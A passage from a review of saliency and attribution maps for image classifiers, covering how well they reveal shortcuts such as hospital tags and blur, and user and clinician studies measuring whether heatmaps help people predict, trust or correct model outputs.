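The maps did much worse with blur, with similarities between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. Part of the reason may be the ideal map, which highlights the whole background even though a network might need only a small part of it to detect the blur. (An appendix gives conflicting values for blur in the bone-age task, from 0.49 to 0.92, so the exact size of the gap between tag and blur is uncertain.)

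To imitate a search for an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the cue. They conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag or the stripes. For the tag in the bone-age task, however, the maps did differ: their similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation, a level the study describes as weak. The comparison would need a baseline, such as the similarity between the maps of two normal networks trained separately. Developers who inspect a single network have no normal copy to compare it with, so they might not notice a fault even if the maps differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts.

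The 2022 paper also includes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale as in the earlier study, and only some of them were told that the classifiers might rely on shortcuts. One group saw only predictions. The others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user has defined with example images. The table gives the median ratings:

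| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty classifiers. The maps were still of some use. With SmoothGrad, the median for faulty classifiers was 3 instead of 4, even without a warning. The participants became less confident in the classifiers but weren't sure that anything was wrong.

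### Why the case reports look better

Researchers publish the shortcuts they find, but a shortcut that someone misses after inspecting a hundred maps usually goes unreported because nobody knows it was there. The aeroplane bands are a rare documented miss, known only because SpRAy later found them. Case reports therefore show that maps can help to find faults, but not how often they do.

The famous cases also involve cues that are easy to see in a heatmap. A tag or a side marker occupies a small area away from the object, so a bright spot there looks wrong. Many shortcuts have no such location. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are slightly brighter than another's, and a classifier's score is simply the average brightness of the $N$ pixels:

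$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel $x_i/N$, so its map is a faint copy of the X-ray. Both maps are faithful, but neither would make a developer suspect that the classifier relies on brightness. The second might even be reassuring, because it highlights bones and other bright anatomy.

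A missing detail is difficult to show for a similar reason, since there may be nothing to highlight. The plain bands were an exception because the missing detail was always in the same place.

As with Rudin's husky, a map can highlight the right area without showing which property of it matters. If a map highlights the shoulder on a chest X-ray, the network could be using the bone, its position or the contrast at the edge of the image. DeGrave and colleagues had to move the shoulders within the images to find out that their position mattered. In both of the famous cases, the map suggested a hypothesis and an edited image tested it. Testing with edited images also protects against false alarms like those in the 2022 study, because adding a tag would not change the prediction of a network that ignores tags.

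### Searching for concepts instead of pixels

Explanations that use concepts such as "hospital tag" or "blurred background" could describe what matters as well as where it is, but TCAV requires the user to think of the concept first. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected reliance on them, but it did not detect reliance on blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not indicate a problem.

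ACE, a related method, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones, so it can't identify a shortcut that the segmentation never isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) introduces DictXAI, which learns a dictionary of recurring patterns from the data and assigns importance to those patterns instead of to pixels. The paper tests it on five small CNNs trained on data with a planted shortcut, aiming to correct the data rather than the network. According to the paper, attribution is a well-established way to detect shortcuts, and the open problem is removing them. The results for blur suggest that detection is well established only for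 some shortcuts.

For diffuse cues, it may be better to examine the dataset without an attribution map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each specialise in one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, the shortcut is available to any classifier trained on that dataset. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method still requires someone to suspect sharpness beforehand, and it doesn't show whether a given classifier relies on it.

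## Experiments on what people can do with the maps

In addition to using attribution maps to find shortcuts, researchers have tested whether the maps help people predict what a classifier will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its advice. The results depend heavily on the task and on what the comparison group saw.

### How to measure success

In forward simulation, the score is the probability that a participant's prediction $h(x)$ for image $x$ matches the network's output $f(x)$:

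$$P\bigl[h(x) = f(x)\bigr].$$

A prediction is correct if it matches the network's output, whatever the true label. If the network calls a husky a wolf, a participant who predicted "wolf" is right. Some researchers hide the maps during the test so that participants can't read the answer off them and have to apply what they learned from earlier examples.

Other experiments show people the network's prediction and ask whether it is correct, to measure how well they spot errors. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that people get right with the network's advice. Reliance is how often people follow the advice, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong.

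Team accuracy can hide over-reliance. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images, someone who accepts all its predictions has a team accuracy of 80 per cent but catches none of its errors. Someone who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and 15 of the 80 correct ones has the same team accuracy but over-relies on the classifier far less.

The easiest measure is to ask people how well they understand the classifier, but people often misjudge this. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants to rate their understanding of an explanation method on a five-point scale. The average rating fell from 3.8 after the task to 3.5 after participants saw their scores.

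### Predicting the network's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a CNN would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images. The CNN had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

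The participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045), but they were no more confident. Both groups scored below the 71 per cent that someone would have got by answering "yes" every time, because the CNN detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four false alarms. The participants had no way of knowing how often it had done so.

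Participants tended to expect the CNN to be right. They predicted a correct output in 67.3 per cent of cases, although the CNN was correct in only 42.9 per cent. Judging by the published averages, the maps helped participants almost only when the CNN was wrong. With the maps, participants' accuracy rose from about 30 to 44 per cent for missed animals and from about 45 to 49 per cent for false alarms, and hardly changed for correct detections. The figures for errors come from only four photographs of each kind, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design can't support firm conclusions about them.

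The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the CNN responded to. Among those with maps, 83.9 per cent of the features named were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline. Without maps the share was 54.6 per cent, and people more often mentioned the background or colour. This focus on what a map can highlight could be a disadvantage if the CNN responds to contrast or lighting, which a map can't show.

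Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves that look alike to non-experts. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Participants studied examples with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for new images without maps. Each participant completed three such sessions, all with the same method.

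One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever is visually striking in the picture, computed without the network. The usefulness score divides a group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking areas, network not used | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
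| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, people who had learned from Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's output correctly 84.1 per cent of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without maps. On the ImageNet photographs, no method helped. Grad-CAM scored best in the first task and worst in the third, but each group had only about 30 people, so small differences between methods mean little. Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall, but Grad-CAM has the highest unweighted average across the three tasks.

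The tasks differ in what people can learn about the classifier. If a classifier relies on snow, that one rule applies to every picture, and a heatmap can show it. The errors of a good ImageNet classifier have many causes, so a map that explains one error may not help with the next.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with a CNN's predicted label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people saw nothing more. Others also saw a heatmap from one of three sources: Grad-CAM; Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence; or a separate program that marks the most prominent object without using the CNN. The last group saw, instead of a heatmap, the three training images of the predicted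 class that the CNN represented most similarly to the photograph.

The researchers used everyday ImageNet photographs with some participants and photographs of 120 dog breeds with others. In each set, a third of the predictions were correct, a third were ordinary errors and a third were errors caused by adversarial changes to the image. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
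|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object, CNN not used | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people scored significantly higher with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and their scores didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap. On dogs, they scored significantly lower with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Two thirds of the predictions were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, higher than any group scored on dogs. People were evidently too willing to agree with the CNN, and on the adversarial dog images an explanation tended to make them agree more.

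Nguyen and colleagues also estimated team accuracy for an ordinary mix of unaltered images. They compared it with the accuracy of the CNN alone, accepting its prediction whenever its confidence passed a threshold. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps beat the CNN alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, even when the heatmaps were unrelated to the CNN. People without heatmaps achieved about half that gain. The maps may therefore have helped by directing attention to the object rather than by explaining the CNN. On dog images, only the group shown similar images beat the CNN alone, with 82.9 per cent accuracy compared with 81.1 per cent.

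In a follow-up with machine-learning researchers, six who saw similar images averaged 76.7 per cent and five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent. The groups are too small for a reliable estimate, but familiarity with heatmaps evidently didn't reverse the result.

Kim and colleagues removed the class names, so that people had to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, on photographs of bird species and on ImageNet, and tested Grad-CAM alongside three networks with built-in explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the class that they thought was correct. For Grad-CAM, they also chose the class that they thought the network had predicted. The results for Grad-CAM, in per cent, were as follows:

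| Task | Chance | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a correct prediction to be correct | 50 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Judged a wrong prediction to be correct | 50 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class, network right | 25 | 71.2 | 51.2 |
| Picked the correct class, network wrong | 25 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| Picked the network's prediction, network wrong | 25 | 53.6 | 35.6 |

With birds, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. The last two rows show why a map may be a poor guide to errors. When the network had misidentified a bird, participants picked out the species it had predicted about twice as often as they would by chance, but they picked out the true species no better than chance.

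Kim and colleagues interpret the 67.2 per cent as confirmation bias, a tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already assumes. Their design can't show that the heatmaps caused the result, because they compared it with chance and not with a group that saw no explanation. They had no such group because, without class names, its members would have had no basis for judging. People may tend to answer "correct" when unsure.

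Another criticism of *HIVE*, made in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), is that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable because people use the scale differently. The paper's other objections concern networks that explain themselves by comparison with training images and don't affect the results for Grad-CAM. The problem with ratings doesn't affect the choice among four maps either, because that task has a right answer.

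### Three methods, three kinds of evaluation

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a single experiment using ratings, tasks and computed scores. They analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class's images a ResNet-50 would classify correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

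| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Energy inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

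The groups didn't differ in satisfaction or in trust in the maps or the classifier. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than both of the other methods, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, did best on four of the seven computed scores. Choosing a method by ratings, by tasks or by computed scores would therefore have led to three different conclusions.

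The differences on the tasks are small, and every group had maps. The experiment therefore shows that Grad-CAM worked slightly better than the other two methods, but not that any of the three was better than looking at the photographs alone.

Smaller surveys show the same split between ratings and tasks. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people maps for a network's top four classes and asked which map belonged to the animal in the picture. Each survey received 20 to 25 responses. People chose correctly 43.9 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 22.2 per cent with Integrated Gradients, where chance is 25 per cent. But Grad-CAM came last of nine methods when people rated how consistently the maps marked the same parts of a bird in different pictures.

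### Experiments with clinicians

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether a map can protect a clinician from a faulty model. They gave clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause, and they assessed two of the cases without AI as a baseline. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

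Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent over the baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 per cent when they saw the biased predictions, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4 per cent figure compares diagnosis using both predictions and explanations with diagnosis using neither, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

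The clinicians' accuracy fell even though the maps showed signs of the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Other clinical experiments report small gains or none. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The surgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so the experiment measured only what the maps added to the prediction. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk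 of bias.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with help from either a black-box AI or an explainable one. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 79.1 per cent with the black box and 83.8 per cent with the explainable AI (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions. The explanations must therefore have helped by reducing false alarms, from about 32 to 23 per cent of X-rays without lesions if these averages are comparable. Both groups had AI advice, so this experiment has the right comparison group.

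The contrast with the *JAMA* study may be partly due to the different tasks. A radiologist can check a suspected lesion by looking at the marked spot, but a marked region doesn't settle whether a patient's breathing trouble comes from the heart or the lungs. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found a similar limit when it observed and interviewed radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not evaluate how the system had arrived at the overall stage.

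Several medical studies measure trust instead of performance. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust was only weakly correlated (0.087) with the overlap between their reasons and the AI's, even though the analysis covered only images on which they agreed with the AI's diagnosis.

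### Do more faithful maps help people more?

Experiments that compare attribution methods give little support to developers' usual assumption that improving a faithfulness score will benefit users. Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted which maps would be useful. Measures of a map's visual complexity were better at predicting where maps would fail.

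Localisation scores haven't been much better at predicting people's accuracy or confidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with people's accuracy and found weak correlations (0.15 to 0.22) for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and practically none in the other cases. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

Kares and colleagues did find some links between the maps' metric scores and how well participants estimated a class's accuracy. Estimates were better when guided backpropagation or LIME maps had good deletion areas, and when Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation maps had more of their energy on the object. Better scores on two other metrics went with worse estimates: insertion area for LIME, and stability for Grad-CAM and LIME.

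The study probably overstates the significance of these links, because all participants saw the same 12 classes but the analysis allowed only for differences between participants, not between classes. Its interpretation of sparseness also seems to be backwards. It treats a low value as the sign of a concise map, but guided backpropagation has the highest sparseness of the three methods and the lowest entropy, which indicates that its maps are the most concentrated. If the interpretation is backwards, two of the links that look reversed are in the expected direction.

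Comparing attribution methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because a Grad-CAM blob and a guided backpropagation outline also look very different. Experiments can instead keep the maps' appearance the same and change only their correctness. Baer and colleagues cite three experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. In one, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they weren't experts. The three experiments measured how well people performed with AI support, not how well they understood the AI, and none tested intermediate levels of correctness.

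### Setting correctness at four levels

Baer and colleagues filled this gap with an experiment on 200 people, using time series instead of images. Each stimulus was a wavy line with 200 points. The line had a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B somewhere along it, and the rest wandered at random, with peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the line on which a simulated AI had supposedly based its decision.

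The researchers chose time series so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A person shown a photograph of a dog can guess that a classifier will say "dog" without looking at the heatmap. Nobody has such intuitions about a random line, so participants had to use the band to do better than chance. The band showed where to look but not whether the answer was A or B. Because the researchers wrote the decision rule themselves, they also knew the correct explanation exactly, which would have been impossible with a trained network.

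Each participant saw explanations at one level of correctness: 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. To lower the correctness, the researchers shifted the band sideways until only that share of it covered the true feature. The bands otherwise looked the same at every level. Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

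| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. It was also lower at 70 than at 85 per cent. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85 than at 100 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be substantial or nil. Accuracy did not fall further between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

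Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. The curve may also flatten simply because participants at 70 per cent were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The result doesn't show that people generally fail to distinguish a poor explanation from a worse one.

Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 80 per cent right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Less correct explanations thus reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Correct explanations helped but were not sufficient. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured band, as if they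 had ignored the line beneath it.

Predicting well also did not always mean understanding the rule. Of the 23 best performers with fully correct explanations, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys, though some of the others may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Participants' own ratings were a poor substitute for the test. When explanations were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent when explanations were fully correct. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43), so users had little means of recognising a bad explanation.

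It is unknown how far this carries over to heatmaps of photographs. A real attribution map can be wrong in many ways other than a sideways shift, and no one can convert a deletion area of 0.3 into "70 per cent correct". Every participant also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a map that is 55 per cent correct is worse than none. It does establish that correctness can affect understanding when people have no other information to rely on, which the experiments with photographs had not shown.

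### Heatmaps that people can adjust

Many people may fail to benefit from a correct explanation partly because of how it appears on the screen. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people who had varying knowledge of machine learning and of birds. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each person tried three types of explanation for a bird classifier, including a heatmap, with one static and three interactive versions of each type.

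The first interactive heatmap had a slider that enlarged or shrank the area shown as important. The second showed the name of the nearest body part when participants moved the cursor over the picture. The third let participants change features of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and the heatmap changed.

With all three types of explanation, participants found that the labels made it easiest to connect pixels with parts of the bird, and they preferred the labels to the static version. Half of them said that the slider made an explanation less overwhelming. Twelve participants found that editing the bird made it more overwhelming, because six features with two options each produce 64 possible pictures. Most people coped by changing one feature at a time and changing it back before trying another. Some still used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the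 static version, much as researchers studying the horse and COVID-19 classifiers edited images to test what a map had suggested.

Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. The explanations were mock-ups and the experiment had no forward simulation, so it is still unknown whether interactive heatmaps improve people's predictions.

### Why the results differ

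Some of the disagreement comes from how hard the tasks were. A map can help only on images where people would otherwise be unsure but could still work out the answer. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in pilot studies that people could easily predict the CNN's output when its score was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the threshold. They therefore chose photographs with scores in between. An experiment with easier or harder images might have found that the same maps had no effect.

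People's own ability to recognise the object also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants often judged a prediction correctly even when the heatmap largely missed the object, presumably because they could see what it was. The benefit of the heatmaps disappeared with images of 120 dog breeds, which few people can tell apart.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) report a forward simulation test of MorphoSHAP, a new method that assigns Shapley values to shapes in the image. Their 43 participants saw a picture masked according to the explanation and named the object in it. They were right 89.7 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. But this task measures whether people can recognise the object, not whether they can predict the network's output. A participant who recognises a clock in the visible part of a photograph would score just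 as well if the network had used something else. The same participants chose MorphoSHAP as the most interpretable explanation in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent, so preference again did not match performance.

What an experiment can show about heatmaps depends on its comparison group. A comparison with chance, as in *HIVE*, can show that maps contain usable information. A comparison with people who see only the network's prediction shows whether the maps add anything to it. A heatmap might still help merely by drawing attention to the main object, so the most informative experiments include a heatmap that has nothing to do with the network. In the husky task, Grad-CAM had a usefulness score of 1.34, well above the 0.95 for such a map. When people judged ImageNet predictions for Nguyen and colleagues, the two kinds of map had almost the same scores, 72.6 and 72.1 per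 cent.

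## What developers, users, clinicians and regulators need from explanations

In the experiments with people, researchers chose the tasks, such as predicting a classifier's output or judging whether its answer was right. People who work with classifiers may want something else from an explanation. A developer may be looking for a bug, a birdwatcher may want to tell two wrens apart, and a hospital may want to know how often a product misses a tumour. Interviews and surveys can reveal what people want, but not whether a heatmap provides it. Participants' ratings of heatmaps have often not matched how well they could use them.

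### Roles, knowledge and goals

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts people by role. Developers build a system, deployers such as hospitals put it into service, users such as doctors act on its output, affected parties such as patients live with the result, and regulators set the rules. The paper draws on more than 100 publications to list what each group wants. For example, developers want to find errors, users want to know how far to trust the system, affected parties want fairness, and deployers want to comply with the law.

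Most of those publications assert that explanations satisfy these wishes without testing it. For trust, Langer and colleagues list 67 sources with no empirical investigation, two with supporting evidence, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive results. None of the 35 sources on legal compliance tested the claim. The review dates from 2021 and covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't measure how well heatmaps work, but it shows that the usual list of needs came largely from researchers' assumptions.

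The review also describes three steps: a method produces information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the better understanding satisfies a wish. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a heatmap correctly highlights the marker on a pneumonia X-ray. One clinician may misunderstand the heatmap and conclude that the software that made it is broken. Another may realise that the model relies on the marker but be unable to retrain the model.

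*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that grouping people by role hides important differences between them. If everyone who receives a model's diagnosis is a "consumer", doctors and patients belong to the same group, although they need different explanations. The paper therefore separates what people know from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field the data come from or the wider social setting. In the pneumonia example, the best person to interpret the map may be a technician who knows that only one hospital uses the marker, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

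The needs in their framework are debugging a model, complying with regulations, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action, understanding how a system uses one's data, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. People in several roles can share a need. For instance, the person affected by a decision may want to contest it, and so may lawyers and activists.

People meet these needs through smaller tasks, such as finding out what information a model uses or assessing whether one prediction is reliable. An attribution map is directly relevant to the first task but much less useful for the second, because a model can rely on the right area and still be wrong, as some of the chest X-ray classifiers were when they mislabelled real abnormalities.

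### Developers

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people in organisations that used machine learning and published the results in 2020. Drawing on these interviews, Suresh and colleagues write that many organisations say they want to give users insight into their systems, but in practice only developers use the explanations. The developers looked for places where a model's logic differed from what they expected, and used what they found to improve the model. The interviews show who used explanations at the time, but not how often the explanations revealed a real fault.

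Developers can also cope with an unreliable map better than the other groups can. They can compute maps for hundreds of images, compare several attribution methods and edit an image to test a suspicion. If a map wrongly suggests that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, the developer can find the error in a few minutes by erasing the tag and running the classifier again. A clinician with one patient and one map usually can't do any of this. But these advantages don't help when a map fails to show a shortcut, because the developer has no suspicion to test.

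People outside the development team may notice faults that developers miss. Suresh and colleagues point out that a model's errors rarely have direct consequences for its developers, so people who work with the model every day are often better placed to find those errors. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, want radiologists to report cases in which a model seems to rely on anatomically implausible features. This is a sensible use of heatmaps in hospitals, provided that developers then test what the radiologists report.

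### Users of a bird-identification app

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginning birders to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to AI developers.

On a questionnaire, the participants said they were curious about almost every aspect of the app's AI. But when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to learn more, ten said they wouldn't go far out of their way. All 20 wanted practical information that would help them work with the app. Eight wanted the app to show its confidence in an identification, and others wanted to know when it was likely to fail.

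The researchers then showed them three real identifications by Merlin, one correct and two wrong, with four types of explanation. They had no access to Merlin's models, so they made the explanations themselves:

| Explanation | What participants saw | Typical reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Red shading over the important areas of the photograph | Intuitive to some, but ten people found it too coarse or uninformative |
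| Examples | Training photographs that the AI considered similar | Easy to understand, but too general |
| Concepts | Features such as "long beak", each with a number for its weight | Close to how birdwatchers reason, but the numbers overwhelmed some people |
| Prototypes | Boxes linking parts of the bird to similar parts in training photographs | The favourite of 14 people, though some found it cluttered |

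Heatmaps divided opinion more than any other type of explanation. Participants often complained that the heatmaps merely highlighted the bird. One asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another found a heatmap informative. The app had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren, and this participant noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight the features that distinguish the two, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow.

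A more faithful attribution method wouldn't necessarily satisfy those who complained. The whole bird may really raise the score for "house wren", just as the muzzle raises the score for both "husky" and "shih-tzu". A contrastive map might come closer to what birdwatchers want, but Kim and colleagues didn't include one.

Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to become better at identifying birds themselves. Seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app, four wanted to learn how to give it better photographs or recordings, and three with AI expertise wanted to send better feedback to its developers. A heatmap is poorly suited to helping people take better photographs, because even if it shows that the app relied on the wing, the user can't tell from it whether to move closer or wait for a side view.

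These are preferences for mock-ups, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations improved people's identifications. One participant feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach people the wrong bird. Another worried that similar photographs would mislead non-experts when the differences between species were subtle. Nguyen and colleagues' results for dog breeds support that concern.

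### What radiologists ask for

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from hospitals in one metropolitan area. Forty-two of the 46 called explainability a prerequisite for trust. Their most common reason for wanting it was to feel confident using a model. Other frequent reasons were to check the features behind its output and to express a degree of certainty in a report.

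The survey compared trainees with senior radiologists, who had more than ten years' experience:

| Answer | Trainees (20) | Senior radiologists (14) |
|---|---|---|
| A model should focus on relevant features | 70% | 86% |
| A model should provide heatmaps | 65% | 79% |
| A model should use standard radiological terms and scores | 0% | 86% |
| Bias in the data or training is a major concern | 45% | 86% |

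Thirteen of 20 trainees and 11 of 14 senior radiologists chose heatmaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference for standard terms and scores, such as those in BI-RADS (a system for reporting findings in breast imaging), is far too large for that. Senior radiologists may have wanted such scores because they can compare them directly with their own, but the survey didn't establish why no trainee chose them.

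Other answers suggest that explanations matter less to radiologists than the 42 out of 46 implies. When they evaluate a model's output, they consider the model's performance first, then its confidence, then the quality of its explanation. Most said that a model that consistently performed as well as radiologists could have a place in their work even if it lacked explainability. People may call something essential when asked about it alone, but give it up when offered something they value more.

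The respondents mainly wanted AI to manage workflow, do routine tasks and flag urgent cases. Very few chose help with rare or difficult diagnoses, where a detailed explanation would be easiest to justify. A radiologist who uses AI to get through routine scans faster has little time to study a heatmap for each one.

Sixteen trainees and ten senior radiologists said they would examine a model's explanation if the model contradicted their diagnosis. Many seniors would also consult colleagues or the literature. These checks are valuable because heatmaps didn't protect clinicians from biased predictions in the *JAMA* experiment. Only half of the senior radiologists thought explainable models could better reveal bias, and the rest were unsure, a caution that fits the evidence on hidden shortcuts.

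### Ten radiologists and a simulated AI

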